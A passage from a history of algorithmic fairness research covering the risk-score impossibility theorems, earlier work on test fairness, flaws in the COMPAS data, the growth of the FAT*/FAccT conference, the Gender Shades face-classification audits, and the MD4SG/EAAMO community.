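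Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score cannot even come close to meeting all three conditions unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing COMPAS with judges' unaided estimates would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one condition over another.

### Equality of opportunity

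Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) chose one kind of fairness in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and showed how to achieve it. In their lending example, equal opportunity means that among people who would repay a loan, the same share in each group gets one. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires that people who would default get loans at the same rate in each group. For a risk score like COMPAS, equalized odds means equal false positive and false negative rates, the measures ProPublica had used.

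"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" rejected statistical parity, which in lending means equal approval rates across groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues had already criticised statistical parity in 2011. The new paper added that when groups default at different rates, the rule forbids even a lender who knows exactly who will repay from approving exactly those applicants. Equal opportunity always allows this. It also becomes easier to satisfy as predictions become more accurate, which suited a field whose main aim was accuracy.

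A lender can apply the method to a finished model without retraining it. Suppose the model's cutoff gives loans to 80 per cent of the people who would repay in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The lender can lower the cutoff for the second group until it reaches 80 per cent. Equalized odds may also require some random decisions. For a yes-or-no model, the best adjustment is the solution to a linear program with four variables. Lowering the cutoff will also give loans to some people who default, which loses the lender money. Hardt and colleagues saw this loss as an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data about the group that the model predicts badly.

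The approach is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it does not require calibration. It also does not need the similarity measure that *Fairness Through Awareness* depended on. In the new paper, people count as similar if they have the same outcome, which lenders already record. However, the method treats those records as correct. Hardt and colleagues also proved that no test using only group, prediction and outcome can distinguish two situations with identical statistics but quite different causes, even if most people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

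### Why theorists took it up

ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* described the new papers as the most far-reaching critique of risk scores so far. In a 2017 notice of the same title, the Wisconsin State Public Defender told defence lawyers that the research could support a challenge to COMPAS and mentioned that the dispute had caught the attention of groups at Google and Stanford.

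The news story was one cause of this work, but not the only one. Kleinberg and colleagues presented their theorem as a formal account of the public debate, and Chouldechova used ProPublica's data throughout her paper. Hardt and colleagues, however, took their motivation from White House reports, as FAT/ML had, and tested their method on credit scores.

The dispute was unusually well suited to theorists. Each side had stated its idea of fairness as a number, so theorists didn't have to start by defining the word. The conflict between the numbers held for every possible program, so it could be studied by proof as well as by experiment. Researchers who also wanted to run experiments could download the journalists' data. Theoretical computer science has a long tradition of proving what no algorithm can do, and in this case such a proof also explained a news story. Several groups reached similar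 conclusions at about the same time, including Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose result closely matched Chouldechova's.

Mainstream reviewers also accepted work of this kind. The paper by Hardt and colleagues appeared in the main proceedings of NIPS in 2016, two years after fairness was the subject of a one-day workshop there. In March 2018, about 50 experts met in Philadelphia to discuss the scientific foundations of fairness, with an emphasis on theory. The resulting review, *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, called the incompatibility of the error rates and PPV "a fundamental impossibility result". It also noted that such statistical definitions protect only the average member of a group and give no meaningful guarantee to an individual.

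### The same argument in the 1970s

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found that researchers on educational and employment testing had worked out similar definitions of fairness, and a similar conflict between them, some four decades earlier. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had prompted people to ask whether the tests used by universities and employers discriminated against black candidates. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts lower results than the group's members go on to achieve, and biased in their favour if its predictions are consistently too high.

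Others objected that Cleary's definition ignored differences in false positives and false negatives between groups with different base rates. ProPublica later made the same complaint about COMPAS. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed what Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without advocating it. By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had described equalized odds.

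Richard Darlington had proved an incompatibility result in 1971, using correlations. Let *a* be the correlation between a person's group and later performance, and *r* the correlation between the test score and later performance. Cleary's definition of fairness requires the correlation between group and test score to be *a*/*r*. Another definition, a relative of equalized odds, requires it to be *a* × *r*. If *a* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the first definition requires 0.4 and the second 0.1. When *r* is positive, the two definitions agree only if *r* is 1, so that the test predicts performance perfectly, or *a* is 0, so that performance is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found corresponding exceptions 45 years later.

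In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness, and soon afterwards the work on definitions seems to have stopped. In 2001 Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing", because the researchers had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test was fair. Several had come to think that the choice of a definition depended on values, which statistics could not supply. A more modest technique survived, in which test designers compare how people of equal ability from different groups answer a single question, and review any question that one group gets wrong more often.

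Policy did not resolve the matter either. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking candidates by percentile within their own ethnic group, a method similar to the data repair that Sorelle Friedler presented at the first FAT/ML workshop. After years of controversy, Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

Chouldechova knew that the testing profession used calibration as a standard, but she cited neither Darlington nor Cole. The new theorems were more general in some respects than the earlier work and much easier to apply to a computer program. Still, the history gives little reason to expect a proof of incompatibility to make people agree on a definition of fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell urged researchers to connect their criteria explicitly to social values and to study what causes disparities.

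### The trouble with the data

ProPublica published its data with the story, and researchers began to test new methods on it. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) described this dataset as perhaps the most widely used in algorithmic fairness and found a mistake in it that earlier users had apparently overlooked.

The journalists' records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The journalists left these people out if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, which wrongly added 998 reoffenders to the data. Barenstein estimated that the true two-year rate of reoffending was 36 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in ProPublica's data. The mistake did not affect the false positive rates in the original story, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it hardly changed the false negative rates.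 It distorted the base rate and PPV, so it mattered more for Northpointe's side of the argument.

A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, while the theorems are usually explained in terms of crimes. Chouldechova pointed out that in 2015 the American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. Many of the people counted as non-reoffenders may have committed crimes without being caught. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference between the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing. Calibration has the same weakness, because black and white defendants with the same score can be equally likely to be arrested without being equally likely to commit a crime.

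In 2021 Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argued that the dataset was a poor benchmark, which is a standard set of data on which researchers compare their methods. The group included psychologists who study risk assessment, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to organise FAT/ML. They found problems in almost every part of the data:

- Officers often record race inconsistently, and the COMPAS data treat "Hispanic" as a race.
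- Past arrests, which researchers use to make predictions, reflect earlier policing.
- Researchers can see whether people reoffend only if a court has released them, and courts may release black and white defendants at different rates.
- The two-year follow-up includes arrests made after a case had closed, although the county used the score to decide about release before trial.

An algorithm that does well on these data may therefore be neither accurate nor fair in a real court. Judges can also ignore a score, and some studies suggest they depart from the recommendations more often for black defendants. Bao and colleagues did not think technical corrections could fully repair the data, because nobody has a reliable record of who commits crimes. A separate, broader criticism is that fairness metrics do not measure the injustice of the system in which the program is used.

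Researchers still had practical reasons to use the data. A survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), credited COMPAS with drawing attention to the subject but judged it limited as a general-purpose benchmark. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepted the criticism but still reported results on COMPAS, to compare its method with an earlier one that had used the same data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025) again used the Broward County defendants as its case study.

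## The FAT* conference, later FAccT

By 2017, a paper on fairness could get into a leading machine learning conference if its mathematics suited the reviewers, as the work of Hardt and colleagues had. A legal analysis of algorithms or a case study of a county's software had no comparable outlet in computer science. People from the FAT/ML circle set up an archival conference called FAT* that would take all of these. The asterisk, pronounced "star", stands for any ending in a computer search, so the name covered FAT/ML, FATREC and the other workshops that had borrowed the acronym.

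### The first meeting

FAT* first met on 23 and 24 February 2018, at New York University's law school. According to a press release on ACM FAccT's website, the general chair was Solon Barocas, who had started FAT/ML with Moritz Hardt. Sorelle Friedler and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University chaired the programme committee, and Joshua Kroll and Suresh Venkatasubramanian dealt with the press. All of them except Wilson had organised FAT/ML. Funding came from the MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. The organisers expected more than 450 people, and the meeting sold out.

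The organisers of FAT* invited papers from computer science, statistics, the humanities and law. Authors had to choose at least one of six topics, which determined who reviewed their papers. Five topics were technical, and all other work went under the sixth, "Law, Policy, and Social Science". Papers could run to ten pages, compared with four at FAT/ML, and authors could submit work they had already presented at a workshop. Someone with a good FAT/ML paper could now publish it formally without submitting it to a mainstream conference.

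Lawyers and social scientists who wanted to keep a paper for a journal could choose the non-archival option, which put only an abstract in the proceedings. Reviewers judged archival and non-archival submissions by the same standard, without knowing which they were reading. Two of the seventeen papers in the 2018 proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, take up a single page each. One, by Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, is about whether European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. PMLR also publishes the proceedings of ICML, so the other papers appeared in a series that any machine learning department would recognise.

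In another paper, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta returned to their experiments on Google's job advertisements. With three co-authors, including the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan, they asked who could be liable under American law if Google had caused the difference in the ads shown to men and women, and who could be liable if the advertisers had.

The programme committee gave two prizes, one for a technical paper and one for a technical paper that was also interdisciplinary. The first went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson, who calculated how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to meet a fairness constraint. Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues won the second for a study of software that helps staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. Friedler said the conference aimed to encourage more work that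 combined statistics with social context in this way.

### A second conference in the same month

Three weeks earlier, on 2 and 3 February 2018, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) had held its first meeting in New Orleans. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the ACM founded it and held it alongside AAAI's large annual conference. Its four chairs were Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM; Huw Price, a philosopher; Gary Marchant, a law professor; and Jason Furman, an economist who had advised President Obama.

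The founders of FAT* had started from unfair decisions about people and had built a community through workshops, while the founders of AIES started from AI as a whole. The AIES founders wanted papers on fairness and transparency, but also on the future of jobs, machines that make moral decisions, and value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge won one of the first prizes for arguing that talk of a race between countries for the best AI is dangerous even if no such race is happening.

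That paper would have been a doubtful fit for FAT*. A year later, the conference's leaders adopted a strategic plan (ACM FAccT, 2019) that limited the conference to sociotechnical problems, meaning problems that arise from a technical system together with the people and institutions that use it. The problems also had to be realistic in the near term, not "purely hypothetical". Many fairness researchers nevertheless published at both FAT* and AIES, which have been about the same size. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 70 papers at FAT* and 68 at AIES in 2020, and 206 and 238 in 2025.

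### "Gender Shades"

The best-known paper of the first FAT* was by Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, a researcher at Microsoft. Buolamwini had found that a face-detection program did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In "Gender Shades: Intersectional Accuracy Disparities in Commercial Gender Classification", she and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as a man's or a woman's. This is a simpler task than face recognition, which identifies the person.

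Part of the problem was that existing test photographs included few women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80 per cent of the people in IJB-A, a benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had lighter skin, and only 4.4 per cent were women with darker skin. A program could therefore misclassify all of those women and still be right more than 95 per cent of the time. In Adience, another common collection, 7.4 per cent were women with darker skin.

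Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Politicians were suitable because they are public figures and their portraits tend to have similar poses and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden), all with an unusually high share of women in parliament. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the set, which they called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

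Annotators then labeled each portrait by gender and skin type. They judged gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. For skin, Buolamwini and Gebru used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to the sun. They did not use race because racial categories differ between countries and people of one race can look very different. A dermatologist made the final decision on each portrait's skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

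In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the programs of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The programs were right between 88 and 94 per cent of the time overall, but their errors fell mostly on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program misclassified about 21 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. For Face++ the rates were 34.5 and 0.8 per cent, and for IBM 34.7 and 0.3 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

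The word "intersectional" in the title comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that courts missed discrimination against black women by considering race and sex separately. IBM's results show a statistical version of this problem. The program misclassified 20 per cent of all women and 22 per cent of all people with darker skin. An auditor who checked gender and skin type separately would have found both figures but missed the 35 per cent error rate for darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned women, at 7 per cent, pulled down the average for women, and darker-skinned men, at 12 per cent, pulled down the average for darker skin.

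Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether photo quality could explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. They repeated the test on only the South African members, who have a range of lighter and darker skin, and the pattern remained. They could not establish its cause. Dark skin may be harder for the programs to process, or it may be associated with facial shapes and hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data, which the companies did not publish. The study also used only two gender labels, as the programs did, and assigned them by how others perceived each person's gender.

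### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company its results before publication. Microsoft replied that it took fairness seriously and had already taken steps to improve its accuracy. IBM announced a new version of its program in the week of the conference. The new version had an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on a set of politicians' portraits that IBM had put together to resemble the original set. Megvii did not reply.

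In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then a student at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini checked these improvements by running the parliamentary portraits through the three programs again. They also tested two programs that the first study had not covered, from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. They presented the results in "Actionable Auditing" at AIES in January 2019. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

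| Program | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 | – | 0.0 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 | – | 0.0 |

All three companies in the first audit had narrowed the gap within about a year, including Megvii, which had not responded. IBM's error rate was still nearly five times what the company had measured itself, although the two sets of portraits were not identical. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in 2018, had error rates close to those the other three had before the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that publicly naming a company puts pressure on it to fix its product.

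The comparison supports this claim but does not prove it. Without figures for Amazon and Kairos from 2017, it is unclear whether those two had also improved. The named companies also knew which test they would face, and could have tuned their programs to portraits of politicians without doing as well on ordinary snapshots. But it is hard to believe that three competitors would all have improved so much for this one group in the same period if nobody had published the results.

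Amazon disputed the findings, objecting that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an out-of-date version and that classifying a face by gender is a different task from recognising whose face it is, which was what police customers used the product for. The second point is correct, and it limits what either study can show about policing. In the spring of 2019, at least 25 AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed a public letter that defended the audit and urged Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. That December, NIST published its own tests of 189 face-recognition programs, broken down by demographic group. In many of the programs, false matches were ten to a hundred times more common for some groups than for others.

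### The outside audit as a kind of research

Researchers had audited companies' systems from the outside before. Tschantz and Datta had done it with Google's advertisements, and the first FAT* already had a reviewing topic called "Measurement and Algorithm Audits". Buolamwini and Gebru added a method that others could copy. They built a test set in which every group was large enough to measure, named the companies, reported errors for combinations of characteristics and gave the companies a chance to respond. Raji and Buolamwini compared this last step to the practice in computer security of telling a manufacturer privately about a flaw before announcing it. Because the test set was fixed, anybody with access to it could repeat the audit after a company claimed to have solved the problem, which had not been possible in the experiments on Google's constantly changing advertisements.

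Buolamwini and Gebru contributed a measurement and the means to make it, rather than a better classifier. This kind of work fits poorly with the standard in the 1999 CRA memo, but at FAT* they could count on some reviewers to regard it as a result. The 2019 conference had a separate track for measurement and audits, with four chairs, according to ACM FAccT's list of that year's committees. By 2020, a whole session dealt with audits and assessments, according to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020) by the data scientist Hongsup Shin. In one of the session's papers, Kristian Lum examined a risk-assessment tool in San Francisco and found that police could raise its recommendation by booking people on charges that courts later dropped.

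### Whether better face recognition is an improvement

Nabil Hassein, a programmer and teacher in New York, had objected to the whole aim six months before the first FAT*. The August 2017 essay "Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition" responded to people who wanted developers to train face recognition on more black faces. Police forces are among the main users of the technology, and they already watch and arrest black people more than others. A program that recognises black faces reliably makes this easier, so black people may be better off with one that fails. Hassein wanted people to oppose the technology instead of helping companies improve it.

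Hassein's argument is strongest for surveillance, where a person gains nothing from being identified. It is weaker where a person needs the program to work, as when unlocking a phone or passing through an automatic passport gate. Errors can also harm the people under surveillance. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in front of his family because a program had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter on video. Hassein could reply that Williams would have been safer without any such program than with a more accurate one.

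The same disagreement came up at the conference. The information scientist Sebastian Benthall, in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, described how Buolamwini and Gebru proudly reported that companies had responded by making their programs more accurate. Some of the audience saw this as a victory for accountability, while others found it hard to celebrate a better tool for automated surveillance. Benthall thought the speakers might have been helping the repressive use of power they meant to resist, and complained that the meeting had passed over the question.

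Campaigners used the audits to argue for stopping the technology as well as for improving it. Buolamwini herself called for a moratorium on police use. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law governing it. The protests were the immediate cause, but the companies' critics had been able to cite the published error rates as specific evidence for two years.

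More broadly, Benthall objected that many of the researchers at the first meeting wanted to turn ethical demands into mathematics. In his view, the results about incompatible definitions had shown that fairness is a political question with no scientific answer. He also thought that computer science had little to do with why large technology companies are powerful or why they abuse their power. They respond to profit, regulation and customers, he argued, and would have reasons to be unfair even with a perfectly fair algorithm. Yet few of the papers criticised these companies directly. More often, Benthall wrote, they were about software that city governments used. He summed up the conference as well-intentioned people looking for "technical band-aids" for social and economic problems, and suggested adding a J to its name, for justice.

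The programme supports the word "few", with some exceptions. Besides "Gender Shades", one paper examined how advertisers could use Facebook to exclude people by race, and another, by Datta, Tschantz and their co-authors, was about Google. Benthall still praised Chouldechova's study of the child-protection hotline and thought that at its best the meeting hardly resembled a computer science conference.

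### Atlanta, Barcelona and a new name

The conference became affiliated with the ACM for its second meeting, held in Atlanta in January 2019. Ekstrand's *CFP*, a notice to a mailing list for historians of computing, announced that the proceedings would now appear in the ACM's digital library. The affiliation suited a meeting that had expanded beyond machine learning, because the ACM publishes conferences in every branch of computing. It also gave a young conference run by volunteers a permanent partner. Under ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020), the ACM must approve each year's budget, but the organisers' own committees choose the chairs, the place and the programme. The conference's leaders also made independence a goal in their strategic plan in January 2019.

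Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, soon granted the conference $500,000 over three years. Luminate's *Advancing our understanding of the impacts of algorithmic systems* reports that more than 500 people attended the conference in Atlanta, many for the first time. Jon Kleinberg and Deirdre Mulligan gave the keynote talks. Hutchinson and Mitchell presented their history of fairness in testing, and another paper showed racial bias in a program that helped guide the health care of more than 70 million Americans. On the last day, participants discussed the future of the conference at a town hall meeting.

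In Atlanta, law, policy and critical work had shared one of eight tracks. For the third meeting, in Barcelona in January 2020, the organisers gave legal scholarship one track and the social sciences and humanities another, and added tracks for practitioners and educators. Maya Ganesh (2019), a member of the new social science committee, explained the reason to a mailing list of internet researchers in _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_. She described FAT* as "primarily a Computer Science + Law conference" that was responding to critical scholarship. The critics had argued that making these systems fair would take more than a computational adjustment. She admitted that people in her fields might look at the earlier papers and conclude that the conference was not for them.

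The other novelty in Barcelona was CRAFT, short for Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency. Its chairs were Seda Gürses, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Venkatasubramanian, who took the idea from a NeurIPS workshop on correcting trends in machine learning. In the call, reprinted in AlgorithmWatch's *CRAFT*, they invited activists, artists, journalists and officials as well as academics to address the field's "blind spots, omissions, or alternative possibilities". Contributors could propose a debate, an exhibition or a visit to a site in the city. One suggested question was how computer science could help draw red lines for systems. The sessions took up part of the main programme on two of the four days.

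Gangadharan and Gürses later published a review of CRAFT. Many sessions had been oversubscribed, and participants liked the less hierarchical formats. But only two of the 52 proposals came from computer scientists, although twelve of the 43 people who reviewed them had a background in computer science or engineering. Only one proposal came from a self-organised community group, while companies were behind 18, and company researchers ran some of the sessions on when not to build a system. The chairs had wanted the field's critics to meet its technical researchers, but most of those researchers had not offered to take part. Gangadharan and Gürses suspected that the pressure to publish was one reason, since a CRAFT session did not produce a paper.

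Abebe and colleagues named the normative turn in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, one of the papers in Barcelona. Shin, who had attended all three meetings, welcomed the new tracks and CRAFT but found the eight minutes allowed for each talk too short. Some computer scientists filled their slides with equations that much of the audience could not follow in that time.

The leaders had announced in Atlanta that the name would change. The old acronym spelled a word commonly used as an insult. According to ACM FAccT's FAQ, the change was meant "to support greater inclusion", and choosing the new name took a year and included suggestions from the community. The by-laws date the new name, FAccT, to 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting opened, and the conference began to use it straight afterwards.

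For the 2021 meeting, which the pandemic moved online, the programme chairs replaced the tracks with ten themes, among them "humanistic theory and critique" and "community-based approaches". In their welcome message, they credited CRAFT for the decision to accept papers that questioned fairness, accountability and transparency as ideas (ACM FAccT, 2021). Social scientists could now make such criticisms in peer-reviewed papers as well as in special sessions. CRAFT continued, with ten sessions.

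### Growth to 2026

The following table draws on the conference's own reports, including *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) and *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Most of the figures for papers published in full from 2020 onwards are Silva's. They are lower than the number accepted, mainly because some authors choose to publish only an abstract. The attendance figure for 2024 comes from the podcast Computer Says Maybe (2024).

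| Year | Place | Submitted | Accepted | Published in full | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York | about 70 | 17 | 15 | 450 |
| 2019 | Atlanta | 162 | – | – | over 500 |
| 2020 | Barcelona | 290 | – | 70 | over 600 |
| 2021 | Online | 328 | 82 | 74 | – |
| 2022 | Seoul | – | – | 174 | – |
| 2023 | Chicago | – | – | 144 | – |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | about 175 | 167 | over 500 |
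| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 218 | 206 | – |
| 2026 | Montréal | 985 | 325 | – | – |

Submissions grew sixfold between 2019 and 2026. Attendance grew much less, judging by the available figures, and was about the same in Rio de Janeiro as in Atlanta. By Silva's count, FAccT published 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, but this only kept pace with the ten conferences in her study as a whole, which include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and together went from 6,946 papers to 20,160. FAccT's share of the total stayed at about one per cent.

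Acceptances jumped in 2026 partly because the programme chairs introduced a revise-and-resubmit stage, which is common in journals but unusual at computer science conferences. Reviewers accepted 109 papers straight away and sent 304 back to their authors, who had about three and a half weeks to improve them. Of these, 216 were then accepted and 88 were rejected. Some of the rejected authors were upset because they had made the changes that reviewers requested.

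The number of reviewers did not keep up, falling from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, when they had 933 papers to assess after the chairs had removed those that broke the submission rules. Authors had to declare any use of generative AI, and the ACM's policy at the time let them use a language model to polish their prose but not to write it. Several reviewers suspected that authors had broken this rule without saying so, and the chairs acknowledged that enforcing it took time away from the substance of the papers.

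### What a separate conference gains and risks

FAccT gave young researchers sympathetic reviewers and a recognized publication, and it also helped them build careers. In 2021, 96 doctoral students applied for its colloquium, in which established researchers advise participants on their work and prospects.

The last of the eight goals in the leaders' 2019 plan was to "avoid being an island", which meant making sure that the rest of computer science engaged with their work and that they engaged with everyone else's. This goal was hard to combine with the conference's efforts to welcome social scientists, because some mathematicians felt less at home as those efforts grew. Gangadharan and Gürses noted in 2020 that theorists were leaving for their own Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, which gave priority to mathematical work and first met that year.

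Silva's count shows that work on race is concentrated in the separate venues. She used language models to classify 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 254 that focused on race. About 55 per cent of them appeared at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference that grew out of mechanism design, although these three published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Race was the focus of about one paper in twelve at the three ethics conferences and one in six hundred at the machine learning and language-processing conferences. Most of the 140 or so papers at the ethics conferences might never have existed without them, but some might also have gone to NeurIPS or ACL, where people who were not already interested in the subject would have had to review them.

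## Mechanism Design for Social Good

In 2016 two doctoral students, Rediet Abebe at Cornell University and Kira Goldner at the University of Washington, started a small reading group called Mechanism Design for Social Good, or MD4SG. It came to play much the same part in mechanism design as FAT/ML did in machine learning. The two movements shared people from early on. Manish Raghavan and Abebe's adviser, Jon Kleinberg, both helped prove the 2016 theorem on risk scores and served on the programme committee of the first MD4SG workshop.

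### Auctions, schools and kidneys

Much of computer scientists' earlier work in mechanism design concerned advertising. While a web page loads, advertisers' programs bid for the empty space on it. If the winner pays its own bid, every advertiser has a reason to bid less than the space is worth to it and to guess what the others will offer. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, an advertiser's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it can do no better than bid what the space is worth to it.

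MD4SG's *1st Workshop on Mechanism Design for Social Good* (2017), an announcement to the field, lists the main applications of mechanism design up to then. Most were commercial or abstract, such as ad auctions, electronic commerce and cloud computing, but two, school choice and kidney donation, already served the public.

Under Boston's well-known school choice system, used until 2005, each school first filled its places with children who had ranked it first, and considered others only if places remained. A child who ranked a popular school first and was rejected could find their second choice already full. Well-informed parents therefore ranked a safer school first, and parents who ranked the schools honestly could lose out.

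Economists helped the city switch to deferred acceptance, a procedure David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every child applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, such as those with a sibling there, and rejects those it has no room for. The rejected children apply to their next choice. Each school compares the new applicants with the children it is holding, some of whom may now lose their places. This continues until no rejected child has a school left to try. Because no place is final until the end, a child loses nothing by applying to their favourite school first, and families can rank the schools honestly.

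In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A national programme can arrange more swaps than a single hospital, but a hospital may keep back the patient-donor pairs that are easiest to match if it fears that the programme will leave some of its own patients without a kidney. At the 2017 workshop, Nika Haghtalab presented a proof that this fear is mostly unfounded if patients choose their hospitals more or less at random. A programme that arranges as many transplants as possible will then probably give each hospital nearly as many as it could have arranged alone.

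Abebe and Goldner wanted MD4SG to cover a much wider range of problems than this earlier work, including low-income housing, refugee resettlement and health care, and they invited experts on those subjects to explain them to the theorists. Both points count against the objection that MD4SG only gave a name to something mechanism designers already did.

### From a reading group to a conference

*A Report on the Workshop on Mechanism Design for Social Good* (Abebe and Goldner, 2018) dates the group's start to September 2017. This must be a mistake, because the workshop grew out of the group and took place on 26 June 2017, and the report cites the group's website as accessed on 16 September 2016. The organisation's history, published by EAAMO, also gives 2016.

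The first three workshops took place at MIT in 2017, Cornell in 2018 and Phoenix in 2019, alongside the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), where many computer scientists in mechanism design publish. Their subjects moved closer to those of FAT/ML. Abebe and Goldner chose bias and discrimination, online labour markets and economic inequality as themes for MD4SG's *2nd Workshop on Mechanism Design for Social Good* (2018). Irene Lo replaced Goldner as co-organiser for the third workshop.

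At the closing panel in 2017, researchers with long experience of such work warned that finding a good question in an interdisciplinary group could take years. They advised students to let conversations with experts guide their research instead of settling on a question beforehand. The panel also discussed a review process in which each paper would have to meet the standards of all the fields involved. This would reassure everyone about quality but make such papers harder to publish than ordinary ones.

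The pandemic forced the fourth workshop online in August 2020. In *Novel Practices and Highlights from the Fourth Workshop on Mechanism Design*, its chairs, Marmolejo Cossio and Monachou (2021), described it as the first independent of EC. EAAMO's history counts it among the workshops held with EC, but the chairs are the better source because they ran the event and wrote about it within months. More than 700 people from 59 countries registered, and Ethiopia had the second-largest group after the United States. The organisers waived the ten-dollar registration fee for 190 people, bought mobile data for 21 participants without internet access, and accepted submissions in Spanish.

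In 2021 the workshop became an archival conference, the ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO). Its organisers say it offers a place to publish work that may not fit elsewhere. The group dropped the name MD4SG in 2024 and has since used EAAMO for all its activities. The sixth conference took place in Munich on 5–7 November 2026 (EAAMO, 2026).

The table gives figures for the years in which the organisers published them. The 2024 figures come from EAAMO's summary of that year's conference, and the 2025 figures come from EAAMO's *Schedule* (2025).

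| Year | Place | Submissions | Contributed talks | Archival papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | 20 | 10 | – |
| 2018 | Ithaca, New York | 30 | – | – |
| 2019 | Phoenix | 65 | – | – |
| 2020 | Online | 138 | 40 | – |
| 2024 | San Luis Potosí, Mexico | 113 | 26 | 13 |
| 2025 | Pittsburgh | – | 32 | 16 |

Submissions doubled in 2019 and again in 2020, but the conference has stayed small, and FAccT published about thirteen times as many full papers as it did in 2025. The community has over 3,000 members from 150 institutions by the count in EAAMO's *Newsletter #4* (2025), up from about 2,000 in 2020. But membership is a loose measure of activity, and 150 people attended the conference in Pittsburgh.

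Half of the talks in 2025 were non-archival, probably in part because economists and operations researchers, like the lawyers at FAT*, wanted to keep their papers for journals. "Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics", by a group that included Abebe and FAT/ML's co-founder Moritz Hardt, was one of the non-archival papers. The programme had also spread well beyond mechanism design. It included papers on school boundaries and electricity markets, but also on cultural bias in medical language models and on how text-to-image systems portray disabled people.

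Foundations paid for much of the early work. The Schmidt Family Foundation and the Institute for New Economic Thinking supported the 2018 workshop. Schmidt Futures and the MacArthur Foundation, which had also funded the first FAT*, helped pay for the next workshop. Later the money came increasingly from the ACM and from the host's region. The sponsors in San Luis Potosí included the city and state governments. In 2026, EAAMO thanked Munich research institutions and the software company Protocol Labs for their support.

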